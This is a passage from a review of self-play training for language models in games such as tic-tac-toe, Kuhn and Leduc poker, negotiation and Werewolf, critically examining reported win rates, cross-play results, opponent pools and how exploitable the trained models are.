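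### Matches between specialists

Liu and colleagues also had the three specialists play one another. This is cross-play, since the models trained separately. Each figure is a specialist's win rate against the other two together:

| Specialist | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Simple Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 57.5% | 45.1% | 30.4% |
| Kuhn poker | 45.5% | 64.2% | 37.7% |
| Negotiation | 40.5% | 40.2% | 62.7% |

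Every specialist did best at its own game, so each had learned something that training on the other games did not provide. This is a weak test of robustness, however, because in each game the specialist's opponents had never trained on it. Cross-play between two poker specialists from separate training runs would better show whether a model had learned poker or had mainly adapted to its own copies, as Lanctot and colleagues found with laser tag.

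The tic-tac-toe specialist lost surprisingly often. If each pair of specialists played equally often and every game had a winner, the three win rates in the column would add up to 150%. They add up to 143.5%, which implies that only about 4% of the games were draws. Even if the tic-tac-toe specialist played in every drawn game, it must have lost at least 36% of its games.

Two good tic-tac-toe players draw every time. After 400 training steps, the tic-tac-toe specialist still lost more than a third of its games to models that had never trained on the game, by making bad or illegal moves. An opponent that looked for those mistakes would presumably beat it even more often.

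### Games that the models had not seen

SPIRAL's models also played games they had not trained on. In Snake, two players steer snakes around a grid, trying to collect apples without crashing. In Truth and Deception, one player tries to mislead another about which of several statements is true. In Pig Dice, a player rolls a die and adds up the points until it chooses to stop, but loses that turn's points if it rolls a 1.

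The largest change by far was in Pig Dice, where the win rate against Gemini rose from 0.2% (one game in 512) before training to about 98% after self-play on other games. Liu and colleagues argue that Kuhn poker teaches a model to weigh probabilities, a skill that Pig Dice also requires.

That can't be the whole explanation, because luck matters too much in Pig Dice for skill to produce such extreme results. Even an excellent player can roll a 1 at any time, so it will regularly lose to a sensible one. A player that wins one game in 512 must be failing at something basic, such as giving a legal reply or ending its turn to keep its points. A 98% win rate against Gemini suggests that Gemini was also failing at something basic.

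The matches between specialists follow the same pattern. At Pig Dice, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games, the tic-tac-toe specialist 56.7% and the negotiation specialist 1.1%. Self-play on some games, but not on negotiation, evidently taught the model to handle the basic demands of a new game.

The gains in other unseen games are smaller and easier to believe as improvements in play. An earlier version of the paper reports that the multi-game model raised the base model's win rate from 16.7% to 51.4% at the bluffing game Liar's Dice, from 20.5% to 39.3% at Connect Four and from 20.6% to 37.2% at Snake. No specialist did better than 31.4% at Liar's Dice, so the mixture of games seems to have helped there. Illegal replies could again account for part of each gain. These results are evidence that the model can play more games tolerably well, but they do not measure how hard it is to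 exploit in any one of them.

### The opponent that SPIRAL never faced

Liu and colleagues trained a small model against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. Researchers train exploiters the same way, so the experiment came close to testing SPIRAL for exploitable weaknesses, although the fixed opponent was Gemini rather than a model trained with SPIRAL. The small model won none of its games at step 16 and 62.5% of them at step 384, which is at least as much evidence of Gemini's weaknesses at Kuhn poker as of the merits of fixed opponents.

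The same software could freeze a finished SPIRAL model and train a new model, an exploiter, against it. A fair comparison would train one exploiter against the self-play model and another against the Gemini-trained model, with the same amount of training for each. If self-play does prevent exploitable habits, the self-play model should be harder to beat. Each exploiter would need to start from a model that already makes legal moves, or it might fail for the same reason as the version trained against random moves.

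Tic-tac-toe can be tested even more thoroughly because it has about 4,500 unfinished positions, few enough for researchers to sample the model's reply many times in each one and calculate a best response directly. Liu and colleagues did not train an exploiter or calculate a best response for any of the games, so they did not measure how much an opponent designed to exploit their models could win. The models roughly matched one held-out opponent at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker but lost most of their negotiation games to it.

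## Tests against search programs, equilibrium players and people

SPIRAL's main outside opponent was Gemini-2.0-Flash, a language model that made many mistakes. Search programs and equilibrium players are better test opponents because researchers know how they choose their moves and roughly how strong they are. People are harder to standardize, but they can notice an opponent's habit and change their play to exploit it.

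How strong a model appears can depend heavily on its opponent. In *SocialGym* (2026), language models played the party game Werewolf against each other and against themselves. GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models, but only 37% when it also played the villagers, probably because its villagers were harder to fool than those of the other models. The 37% alone would have made its werewolves look weak.

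### What a search program can reveal

Monte Carlo tree search, the usual search opponent in these tests, chooses a move by simulating many games from the current position. It first tries every legal move, then concentrates on those that have done best so far. More simulations make the program stronger. With 100 simulations, it can try each of the nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe about eleven times, but with ten simulations at Connect Four, it can try each of the seven columns only once or twice.

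A researcher can make tree search a stronger or weaker opponent by changing the number of simulations it runs. A language agent in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* won 56.59% of its games against random moves, 35.24% against the weakest version of tree search and 5.40% against the strongest. A win rate against tree search therefore means little without the number of simulations.

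Tree search is good at punishing tactical mistakes, such as failing to block a line, but less good at finding a particular player's habits. It keeps no record of earlier games, and it avoids a trap that a good player would escape, even if this opponent would fall into it every time. All nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe lead to a draw with perfect play, so a perfect search rates them equally, even if the model answers one of them badly. Tree search also requires a short list of legal moves, which rules out Adversarial Taboo, and in its ordinary form it requires the whole position to be visible, which rules out poker.

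Researchers can also use search to grade a model's moves directly. Nagar and Tan compared every move their trained tic-tac-toe model made in full games with the best moves found by exhaustive search, and 77% were optimal. The model lost 84 of its 154 games, all to stronger models and through play rather than forfeit. Its draws in all 16 games against one small commercial model therefore don't show that it played perfectly.

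### How MARSHAL trains its models

Yuan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, which could already reason at length and follow instructions, unlike the base model in SPIRAL. They trained a separate specialist model on each of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, and a generalist on all three. In Hanabi, two players see each other's cards but not their own, and earn a shared score by playing cards in the right order.

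MARSHAL's method differs from SPIRAL's mainly in how it credits individual moves. If $r_j$ is the reward a player receives at turn $j$ and the game has $K$ turns, the credit for turn $k$ is

$$A_k=\sum_{j=k}^{K} r_j-\bar R_p,$$

where $\bar R_p$ is the average of these sums for seat $p$ in the current batch. A move gets credit only for what happens from that turn onwards. If a Hanabi team scores a point at turn 2 and another at turn 5, moves up to turn 2 count for two points, the next three for one, and later moves for none.

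In tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, however, the result comes only at the end of the game, so it adds the same amount to every move's credit. Credit differs between turns only because of small extra rewards of 0.05 for a readable reply and up to 0.5 for a short one. MARSHAL's training therefore doesn't distinguish a winning move from an earlier blunder in the same game any better than SPIRAL's does.

Yuan and colleagues consider both the turn-by-turn credit and the separate seat averages critical, but the evidence from tic-tac-toe is mixed. Training the tic-tac-toe specialist without separate averages raised its average result in the first seat against a 100-simulation search program from 0.506 to 0.654, where 1 means winning every game and −1 losing every game. Its result in the second seat barely changed. This version did worse at Connect Four, so separate averages may help more with new games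 than with the one the model practised.

### Results at tic-tac-toe and Connect Four

Each model played 1,000 games per setting. The table gives average results on the same scale from −1 to 1, with the first-seat result listed before the second-seat result. The last row shows results for a model trained against the 100-simulation program instead of against itself.

| Model | Tic-tac-toe, 100 simulations | Tic-tac-toe, 1,000 simulations | Connect Four, 10 simulations | Connect Four, 100 simulations |
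|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 0.403 / −0.629 | −0.374 / −0.687 | −0.462 / −0.912 | −0.902 / −0.998 |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 0.506 / −0.358 | −0.278 / −0.379 | −0.387 / −0.703 | −0.858 / −0.974 |
| Generalist | 0.544 / −0.419 | −0.302 / −0.450 | −0.421 / −0.780 | −0.871 / −0.979 |
| Trained against search | 0.760 / −0.161 | −0.378 / −0.162 | −0.593 / −0.887 | −0.939 / −0.990 |

Self-play helped at tic-tac-toe, especially in the second seat, where a player mostly has to defend. In that seat, the specialist's result against the stronger program improved from −0.687 to −0.379. The self-play models had never trained against tree search, so the gain wasn't limited to familiar opponents.

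They were still poor players. The generalist averaged −0.302 in the first seat and −0.450 in the second, so it lost at least 30% and 45% of its games, respectively. Because the game value is zero, its average loss in each seat is also a lower bound on its exploitability there.

Connect Four was new to all the models. The specialist again did better than untrained Qwen3-4B, but it lost most of its games to a program running ten simulations per move, and almost all of them when the program ran 100. Its training on the small board helped in the larger game but did not make it a competent player.

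Some losses in the table may be forfeits for unreadable replies. The tic-tac-toe specialist lost 9.6% of its Mini Hanabi games because its replies were too long. The averages don't separate these forfeits from losses through play.

### Results at poker

Yuan and colleagues used an exact equilibrium player for Kuhn poker. For Leduc hold'em (also called Leduc poker), a larger toy game, they closely approximated one by running an equilibrium-finding algorithm for 500 million rounds. The figures are average chips won per game, given for the first seat and then the second.

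| Player | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | −0.148 / −0.141 | −0.629 / −0.691 |
| SPIRAL model | −0.301 / −0.149 | −0.870 / −0.706 |
| Kuhn poker specialist | −0.107 / −0.103 | −0.460 / −0.327 |
| Generalist | −0.114 / −0.141 | −0.483 / −0.487 |
| Trained against the Kuhn equilibrium | −0.114 / −0.117 | −1.124 / −1.003 |
| Game value | −0.056 / +0.056 | −0.086 / +0.086 |

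There is no clear sign that training helped at Kuhn poker. Results vary so much from hand to hand that an average over 1,000 hands has a margin of error of about 0.08 chips. The specialist did about 0.04 chips better than the untrained model in each seat, which could easily be luck.

The second-seat results reveal blunders, the only mistakes that lose chips on average against an equilibrium player. The generalist lost 0.141 chips per hand there, about 0.2 chips below the game value, a gap too large to be luck. In the first seat, its shortfall of 0.058 chips was within the margin of error, but that doesn't show that its play there is safe. The cautious player that never bluffs has an exploitability of 2/9 of a chip, yet it would have outscored every model in the table from the second seat.

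Surprisingly, the SPIRAL model did worse in the first seat than untrained Qwen3-4B, even though it had practised Kuhn poker. Its skill may have depended on the format it trained on. SPIRAL's prompts are worded differently from the ones in this test and seem to describe a match of several hands, whereas this test used single hands.

The headline gain in unseen games is 28.7%, at Leduc hold'em. The published poker scores fit a scale that sets the worst model in the comparison at 0 and the game value at 100. The generalist scores about 55 on this scale, untrained Qwen3-4B 38 and the SPIRAL model 26. The 28.7 is therefore the generalist's lead over the SPIRAL model in percentage points. Its lead over Qwen3-4B, the model it started from, is about 16 points. Yuan and colleagues give the largest gain as 28.1% on slides for a 2026 conference.

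The generalist's lead over the untrained model is 0.175 chips per game of Leduc hold'em. A player can lose up to 13 chips in one game, so luck could explain part of that lead. The Kuhn specialist's lead of 0.27 chips is more convincing. Oddly, its gain is clearer in Leduc, the larger game, than in Kuhn poker, the game it practised. Both models still lost far more than the game value.

Yuan and colleagues also report a gain of 22.9% at Simple Hanabi, a larger version of the cooperative game. The model played with a copy of itself, so the score doesn't measure how well the model would play with other partners.

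### Self-play compared with a fixed search or equilibrium opponent

Yuan and colleagues trained one model against the 100-simulation program at tic-tac-toe and another against the equilibrium player at Kuhn poker. They conclude that models trained against fixed opponents overfit, and that self-play is essential for robust policies.

On a scale where 100 means winning every game, the tic-tac-toe model trained against a fixed opponent scored 88.00 when moving first and 41.95 when moving second, compared with 75.30 and 32.10 for the self-play specialist. The comparison favours the fixed-opponent model because the test opponent was the program it had trained against, which the self-play specialist had never played before.

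The stronger search program gives a fairer comparison, though it is closely related to the training partner. In the first seat, the fixed-opponent model's result fell from 0.760 to −0.378, about the same as the untrained model's and worse than the self-play specialist's −0.278. It had apparently learned to exploit mistakes that the stronger program didn't make. In the second seat, its result stayed at −0.162, far better than the specialist's −0.379, so its defence seems to have been sound enough to hold up against the stronger program. Averaged over both seats, it did slightly better than the specialist, −0.270 against −0.329.

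The case for self-play here rests on results in other games, not on stronger tic-tac-toe. At Connect Four against a search program running ten simulations, the fixed-opponent model scored 20.35 and 5.65 on the 100-point scale, compared with 30.65 and 14.85 for the self-play specialist. It also did much worse at both versions of Hanabi, but about equally well at the two poker games. These results show skill transferring to new games, which is valuable but different from robustness to new opponents in a familiar game.

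The Kuhn poker model did much worse. It lost every game of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, in both seats and against both strengths of search program, and scored zero in both versions of Hanabi. Bad strategy probably isn't the cause, because even random legal moves should occasionally draw or win against a program that runs 10 or 100 simulations. Unreadable or illegal replies would explain all these results, since they also reduce a Hanabi score to zero.

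The model's losses at Leduc hold'em, 1.124 and 1.003 chips per game, are close to the one-chip ante a player loses by giving up immediately. Its mathematics scores had barely changed, so it could still reason outside the games. It may have learned to answer "pass" or "bet" whatever the game, although the self-play specialist, which also trained only on Kuhn poker, did not have this problem. There was only one such run, so the failure may also have been due to chance in training.

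An equilibrium player is also a poor training partner because it doesn't punish predictable play, so a model trained against it has no incentive to bluff at the right rate, or at all. On Kuhn poker itself, this model's results were indistinguishable from those of the self-play specialist.

*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* separately found that agents trained by self-play improved more on average than agents trained against random moves or tree search. Against strong search programs, the agent made too few good moves to learn from.

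### Self-play in a bargaining game

An earlier paper, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024), compared self-play-trained models with both people and another language model, using a bargaining game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls), which they value differently. They negotiate in ordinary language, then each privately submits a list of the items it wants. If the two lists cover every item without overlap, each player gets the value of its items. Otherwise both get nothing.

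If the players' items are worth $X$ and $Y$ points to them, the first player's reward is

$$R_1=X+\lambda Y,$$

and the second player's is $Y+\lambda X$. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 makes the game cooperative, 0 makes each player care only about its own points, and −1 makes the game zero-sum. Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 separately for each setting. In each of up to ten rounds, it played 500 games against itself and trained on the conversations that had earned more than the average reward.

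The results with people were good in the two settings that aren't zero-sum. Liao and colleagues paid online workers mainly by the point and collected 1,175 games. The table gives the average score before training, the best score reached, and the share of games with people that ended in a deal before and after training.

| Reward | Score against its own copy | Score with people | Deals with people |
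|---|---|---|---|
| Own points only ($\lambda=0$) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Both players' points ($\lambda=1$) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% |

In games with people, the models improved mostly by reaching more deals rather than better ones. When each player's only goal was to score points for itself, scores rose over the training rounds (a correlation of 0.29), but among games that ended in a deal, the correlation was −0.04. For deals between copies of the model, it was still 0.34, which suggests that the model had learned to get better deals from its own copy but not from people.

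Conversations in this setting also became shorter and used a smaller vocabulary, while those in the cooperative setting became longer. Liao and colleagues found no sign that the models had learned higher-level negotiating tactics. After training, only 49% of games with people in the own-points setting ended in a division where neither player could do better without the other doing worse.

Scores against a copy also hid a decline in play with people. In another run in the own-points setting, the model trained first on games played by GPT-4 and then through self-play. Between the second and third rounds of self-play, its score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6, while its score against its own copy fell only from 5.8 to 5.6.

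### The zero-sum version

After self-play training in the zero-sum setting, the model reached more deals with a copy of itself, but it did not improve significantly against GPT-4 in 100 games per round. About 95% of preliminary games with people ended without a deal, so Liao and colleagues left this setting out of the main human trial.

The cause was a convention the model had learned in self-play. It submitted the list of items that the other player should receive, instead of its own. When both copies did this, their lists were still compatible, but the model's list usually didn't fit with that of a person or GPT-4. Liao and colleagues blame the scarcity of rewards. Few early games ended in a deal, so a strange habit that produced deals could dominate the training examples. To have enough examples, they had also trained on games that ended in a deal but earned zero reward, which encouraged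 the model to agree even when it gained nothing.

However, failing to reach a deal isn't necessarily bad play in the zero-sum version. A player can guarantee at least zero by always claiming every item, because the lists clash and both players get zero if the opponent claims anything, and the player wins if the opponent claims nothing. The 95% figure therefore shows that the model could not cooperate on a deal with people, but it doesn't show that people could beat it.

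The convention could also make the model exploitable, though Liao and colleagues did not test this. Suppose the players are dividing three books, two hats and a ball, and the model demands everything except the ball. It then follows its convention and submits a list containing only the ball. An opponent that knows the convention can claim the books and hats, and can therefore take more when the model demands more in conversation. GPT-4 and people new to the model are unlikely to find this trick, but a trained exploiter or a patient person might.

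### Newer tests with people

More recent human tests use Werewolf. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) trained part of its agent on records of self-play games and tested it with 16 volunteers. Each volunteer played five games, always as the only person among six AI players drawn at random from several kinds. The agent had the highest win rate of any player and received the fewest votes from the volunteers, who won 40% of their games.

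This shows that the agent could avoid suspicion among people it had not trained with. But with six AI players in every game, most of its opponents and teammates were programs. Volunteers also had little time to notice and exploit its habits in five games, especially the two of the 16 who had never encountered Werewolf before. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) used a similar design, with one person among four AI players and five games per volunteer, and its agent also came first among the AI players.

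In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), people judged finished Werewolf games without knowing which model had played them. The researchers first removed games with invalid output. Judges can say whether a model's play looks different after training, but they can't probe it for weaknesses. Removing games with invalid output also excludes some of the failures that an unfamiliar opponent might cause.

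No published study appears to have tested SPIRAL's or MARSHAL's models against people. Kuhn poker would suit such a test because the rules take a minute to learn and hands are short. If a person gained 0.2 chips per hand above the game value by exploiting a habit in the model's play, about 170 hands would be enough for the gain to exceed the margin of error. The volunteers would need to play the same model throughout and see its cards after each hand so that they could find its habits, and earn money for winning so that they had a reason to look.

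## Training against a wider range of opponents

A model that plays only itself faces one opponent at a time, always with habits close to its own. One remedy is to vary the opponents, so that a habit that works against one of them fails against another. Researchers who train game-playing programs have four main ways of doing this, and the resources each one needs change when the players are language models.

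### Four ways to build an opponent pool

The simplest pool consists of earlier versions of the model. The software saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, draws an opponent from the saved copies before each game, and updates only the current version. This discourages cycling, because the current version loses games if it relies on a trick that beats the latest copy but loses to an older one. Each copy takes up little storage, about 8 gigabytes for a model with four billion weights, but training requires more play. In self-play the model can learn from both players' replies, whereas against an old copy it learns only from its own, so it has to play about twice as many games for the same amount of data.

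A league adds players trained only to find faults. The best-known example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained in 2019 to play the video game StarCraft II. Its main players trained against current and past league members, while exploiters trained only against the main players, so they could use tricks that would fail against other opponents. When an exploiter won often enough or reached its time limit, a frozen copy of it joined the league and the exploiter started again from its initial weights. Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo followed a similar loop. For a language model, each exploiter requires another training run. A SPIRAL run took 25 hours on eight GPUs, so ten exploiters trained for that long each would add more than ten days.

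Policy-space response oracles, a method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, build the pool from best responses. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, describe the loop:

1. Play the policies in the set against one another and record the average results.
2. Find an equilibrium of the smaller game in which a player can only choose one of these policies.
3. Train a new policy to earn as much as possible against that equilibrium mixture.
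4. Add the new policy to the set and repeat.

In rock-paper-scissors, a set of policies that starts with only "always rock" first adds the best response, "always paper". The equilibrium between these two is to play paper every time, so the next policy added is "always scissors". With all three in the set, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat it on average. A learner that trained only against its latest policy would return to "always rock" after "always scissors".

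At 1,000 games for each of the 190 pairs, filling in the table of results for twenty policies takes 190,000 games, probably more than 19 times as many as a whole SPIRAL run. Training twenty best responses at 25 hours each would take another three weeks. Hennes and colleagues avoid this training by having Gemini 2.5 Pro read the current opponents' code, or a description of it, and write each best response as a short program.

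Researchers can also script opponents with set habits, such as bluffing with every bad card. The training software picks a script, has the model play one or more games against it, updates the model and picks again. A script takes almost no computing power to run. The researchers know exactly which habits the model has trained against, but the pool includes only habits that someone thought of.

### Changing a single opponent

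Two studies changed the training opponent without widening the pool. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* introduced a method called SCO-PAL, which rates individual moves. The model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, played 1,000 games against a chosen opponent in each of six games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Kuhn poker. For each move $a$ in each position $s$, the software calculated the share of games that the model went on to win:

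$$r(s,a)=\frac{N_{\text{win}}}{N_{\text{all}}}.$$

The model first learned to imitate moves that scored above 50%. Further training then made those moves more likely and the others less likely.

The researchers compared eight training opponents: a random player, the model itself, and tree search at six strengths from 5 to 1,000 simulations. Self-play, which gave the best average result, also produced the greatest variety of moves and the most even split between good and bad ones. The amount of data alone doesn't explain self-play's advantage, because results got worse when the researchers duplicated examples from games against the weakest search program to match the number from self-play.

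Part of this result may come from the rating rule. The untrained model rarely beat the strongest search program, so most of its moves in those games, including sound ones, would score below 50%, and training would make them less likely. A 50% threshold makes sense against an equal opponent, but a fairer test of strong opponents would compare each move with the model's usual result against the same opponent. The experiment therefore doesn't show that strong opponents are bad training partners in general.

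The final model scored 54.76% against an April 2024 version of GPT-4, counting draws as half a win. It scored 10.57% against tree search with 1,000 simulations, up from 5.75% before training. About five sixths of that gain came from Kuhn poker, where its score rose from 20.9% to 45%. It averaged less than 4% in the other five games, including zero at Connect Four and Nim. The search program evidently exploited many mistakes that GPT-4 did not.

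SCO-PAL also includes a small test of training against old checkpoints. After one round of self-play, the model trained on games against its untrained original, and then on games against its previous version. Its results improved at first but fell slightly in the last round, a drop the researchers attribute to overfitting. No parallel run continued with ordinary self-play, so the old opponents may not have caused the drop.

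In *GIFT*, the choice of training opponent made a large difference to how well a model played tic-tac-toe. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct won 1% of its test games against Gemini-2.5-Flash. It won 46% after training against Gemini itself and 75% after training against Qwen3-14B. *GIFT* attributes the difference to Qwen3-14B being the stronger player, since it wins 66% of its games against Gemini.

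A 29-point gap is too large to be luck over 100 test games per model, but each figure seems to come from a single training run. The test also counts only wins, while training gave a draw half the reward of a win, so a model that had learned to draw safely would look weak. In Who Is the Spy, training against Gemini did slightly better, 38% to 33%, which could easily be chance. Each model in this comparison trained against one kind of opponent, so the results test the choice of opponent rather than the variety of opponents.

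### Training against several opponents

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, compared a pool with a single opponent directly. They trained Qwen3-4B to learn about its opponent over a series of three games. After each game, the model writes a short reflection, which it can read during the next. If game $n$ earns $R(\tau_n)$, the model's reward for it is the improvement on the previous game, $R(\tau_n)-R(\tau_{n-1})$, with $R(\tau_0)=0$. Over the series, everything but the last result cancels:

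$$R(\tau_1)+\big[R(\tau_2)-R(\tau_1)\big]+\big[R(\tau_3)-R(\tau_2)\big]=R(\tau_3).$$

Apart from a discount on later games, the model therefore loses nothing by using the first two games to find out how its opponent plays.

For tic-tac-toe, half of the pool used tree search and the rest was a mixture of random players and players that favour certain patterns. A comparison model trained against one fixed opponent, apparently a search program with 100 simulations, and did slightly better against that program than the pool-trained model did. Against a program with 1,000 simulations, which neither model had played before, the pool-trained model reached a 100% draw rate after fewer games.

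This is modest evidence that varied opponents help, because the stronger program plays the same way as the weaker one but makes fewer mistakes. The rise to 100% may not show adaptation either. Yang and colleagues count a series as a success if the model succeeds at least once in the first $k$ games, although they also describe the figures as results of the final game. The model drew 81.2% of its first games. A player that learned nothing and had an 81.2% chance of drawing each game would draw at least one of three games 99.3% of the time.

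Their other comparisons are also uncertain. The pool-trained model succeeded against the 100-simulation program 67.2% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a model whose pool had more pattern players. The second model had less practice against tree search, the test opponent. The success rates are all multiples of 1/128, so they probably come from 128 series each, and a gap of nine points could be due to chance. In Kuhn poker, the trained model succeeded 65.6% of the time and a prompted model without training 64.8%, a difference of one series in 128.

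The pool required a change to the training method. Beating a random player is less impressive than beating tree search, so comparing the two results directly partly rewards a model for having drawn an easy opponent. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each result only with results against the same kind of opponent. When they mixed the kinds in these comparisons, success fell from 67.2% to 54.7%.

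*EpiAgent* (2026) varies the opponents in self-play by giving each copy of the model a private persona in its prompt. In Kuhn poker, a copy may have to play in a balanced, aggressive or conservative way, or call almost every bet. In a game of bargaining over an item's price, it may have to be patient, balanced or in a hurry. This requires few extra resources because all the opponents share one set of weights.

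Before each move, the model guesses the other player's hidden persona and then chooses its move in light of the guess. Training alternates between the two steps every ten updates. The guess earns a reward according to how well it predicts what happens next:

$$\log p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,z,\hat z),$$

where $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $h_t$ the history, $a_t$ the model's move, $z$ its own private information and $\hat z$ its guess. The same language model calculates this probability, so training never needs to reveal the true persona.

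The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct this way and tested it in cross-play against three prompted players and a model trained by ordinary self-play. Their model had the highest average reward in both games and both seats. In Kuhn poker, much of its lead over the prompted players came from their illegal moves, which ended the match with a penalty of 3, three times the penalty for losing. The prompted players made illegal moves in 23% to 55% of matches, compared with about 0.05% for each trained model.

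*EpiAgent*'s lead over the ordinary self-play model is more informative. A five-hand Kuhn poker match was worth +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *EpiAgent* averaged +0.096 in one seat and +0.070 in the other, which corresponds to winning about 55% and 54% of matches. The first figure has a standard deviation of 0.145 across test runs, so the advantage is small and uncertain. In bargaining, a seller scores 0 for the worst price it should accept and 1 for its target price. *EpiAgent* scored 0.304 as the seller against the ordinary self-play model, which scored 0.238 as the seller against a copy of itself.

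The test opponents did not appear in training, but the personas that told them which habits to adopt all came from the same short list used in training.

### Exploiting others without becoming exploitable

*MAGE* and *EpiAgent* both train a model to recognise and exploit its opponent's style of play. A model that does this well wins more against weak opponents, but it may also become easier to exploit, because any departure from equilibrium play that punishes one opponent's habit creates a weakness that a different opponent can punish.

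For example, the cautious Kuhn poker player never bluffs. The first player's best response is to bet with the King or the Jack, and to pass with the Queen and fold if the opponent then bets. This wins an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand, while an equilibrium policy loses an average of 1/18 against the same opponent.

Now suppose we replace the cautious player with one that knows the first player's new policy. The first player passes only with the Queen and then folds to a bet, so the new opponent always bets after a pass. When the first player bets, the new opponent calls with the King or the Queen and folds the Jack.

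| First player's card | New opponent's card | Moves | First player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | bet, bet | −2 |
| Jack | King | bet, bet | −2 |
| Queen | Jack | pass, bet, pass | −1 |
| Queen | King | pass, bet, pass | −1 |
| King | Jack | bet, pass | +1 |
| King | Queen | bet, bet | +2 |
| Average | | | **−1/2** |

The first player now loses half a chip per hand. Its exploitability has risen from zero to $1/2-1/18=4/9$ of a chip, twice the 2/9 it gained by adapting to the cautious player. Over 90 hands, it would win 15 chips from the cautious player but lose 45 to the new one, whereas an equilibrium policy would lose 5 to either opponent.

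An opponent can also set this up on purpose. It loses five chips by pretending to be cautious for thirty hands, then wins them back in ten hands by exploiting the first player's adaptation. After that, it profits until the first player notices the change. The first player can limit this risk by adapting only partly. If it plays the adapted policy in a random quarter of hands and the equilibrium policy in the rest, it breaks even against the cautious player, and its exploitability is at most 1/9.

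Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, show how much a player can gain by adapting and how a change of behaviour reduces that gain. They keep the player's weights fixed and use reinforcement learning to train a second model, which reads each finished game and writes notes of up to 512 tokens for the next one. Experienced players wrote strategies for the opponents, a language model expanded the list, and people checked the results. Each opponent was a copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with one of these strategies in its prompt. The strategies held out for testing had the same general aims as the training strategies but had different triggers or became apparent at a different stage.

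In rock-paper-scissors, each game had six rounds, and the score was rounds won minus rounds lost. Over five games against held-out opponents, the player averaged 0.43 without notes and 3.28 with them. Telling the player the opponent's true strategy raised its score only to 0.75, so the notes did more than identify the opponent. They turned the second model's observations into instructions the player could follow. In limit Texas hold'em, the player lost an average of 1.36 chips per game without notes and won an average of 2.03 with them.

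The gain in hold'em fell to 1.21 chips when the opponent changed strategy every two games, and to 1.25 when the opponent also kept notes, written by DeepSeek-V3.2. Cai and colleagues explain that the player's notes go out of date when an opponent reverses its behaviour after the player has committed to a counter-strategy. The player still did much better than without notes, but an opponent using DeepSeek's notes posed little threat, since the same player lost 0.78 chips per game when it used them itself. Choosing at random in rock-paper-scissors would average zero against every opponent, so no one could exploit it. Cai and colleagues didn't train an opponent to exploit the player with notes, so how much it could lose is unknown.

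The belief test in *EpiAgent* suggests how much an opponent might gain by misleading the model. When a random persona replaced the model's guess about its opponent's persona, the model's average Kuhn poker reward in one seat fell from 0.181 to 0.049. Random guesses are sometimes right, so an opponent that imitated another persona might lower the reward further.

### A poker player with a mixed pool

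The clearest results on opponent habits held out of training come from a small poker network, not a language model. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained the network against opponents from three sources: a league that keeps only the strongest past versions, a collection of old checkpoints that preserves weaker versions with unusual habits, and a set of scripted players, including one that follows the same rule as the cautious Kuhn player. Part of the network takes all earlier hands against the current opponent as input.

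In Leduc poker, the player won 1.10 betting units per hand from the scripted players it had trained with and 1.16 from twelve new ones. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the earlier hands from the same network, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52. A network trained only in the league won about 0.5 from the familiar players. The additional opponents therefore seem to have helped mainly because the player could remember what each one had done. In Kuhn poker, winnings against the seven held-out players were only 0.10, partly because one of them plays an equilibrium policy, which nobody can beat on average.

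After training, the network nearly broke even with an equilibrium player at Leduc. Murgoci and colleagues present this as evidence that exploiting weak players hadn't reduced its basic strength. But the first player's adapted policy in the worked example would also pass this test. It would lose 1/18 of a chip per hand to an equilibrium player, the same as perfect play would, despite its exploitability of 4/9.

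### Average results and worst results

Hennes and colleagues come closest to measuring the worst case. They tested players in 1,000-round rock-paper-scissors matches against 43 programs from past competitions, and reported each player's average result and its worst result against any single program. The table gives rounds won minus rounds lost.

| Player | Average over 43 programs | Against its worst opponent |
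|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method | −0.5 | −8.6 |
| Regret minimizer trained by self-play | +164.8 | −16.3 |
| Response oracles, programs improved by evolutionary search | +50.5 | −25.2 |
| Response oracles, programs revised after feedback | +159.8 | −37.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B, predicting the opponent's next move | +193.2 | −67.2 |
| Response oracles, neural networks | −108.9 | −423.2 |

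Gemma, which had no special training, predicts the opponent's next choice from the match so far and plays whatever beats it. This gave it the highest average in the table but also the second-largest worst loss. The self-play regret minimizer did well on both measures, so a player doesn't always have to give up one for the other.

Even these worst results are only lower bounds on exploitability, because the 43 programs were written for competitions against other programs, not to beat these players. An opponent that ran its own copy of Gemma on the same history could often predict Gemma's choice and beat it, perhaps in most of the 1,000 rounds.

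None of the language-model studies above reports training an exploiter against its finished model. Their results therefore measure performance against particular opponents and provide little evidence of how hard the models are to exploit.

Training against a wider pool of opponents seems to improve results against held-out opponents when the player remembers earlier games and the new opponents resemble the old ones. Murgoci and colleagues provide good evidence of this for poker networks. Cai and colleagues show that a language model's notes can carry over to new opponents, but they didn't compare a wide training pool with a narrow one. The case for such a pool is still weak for a language model that starts each game with no memory of earlier ones.

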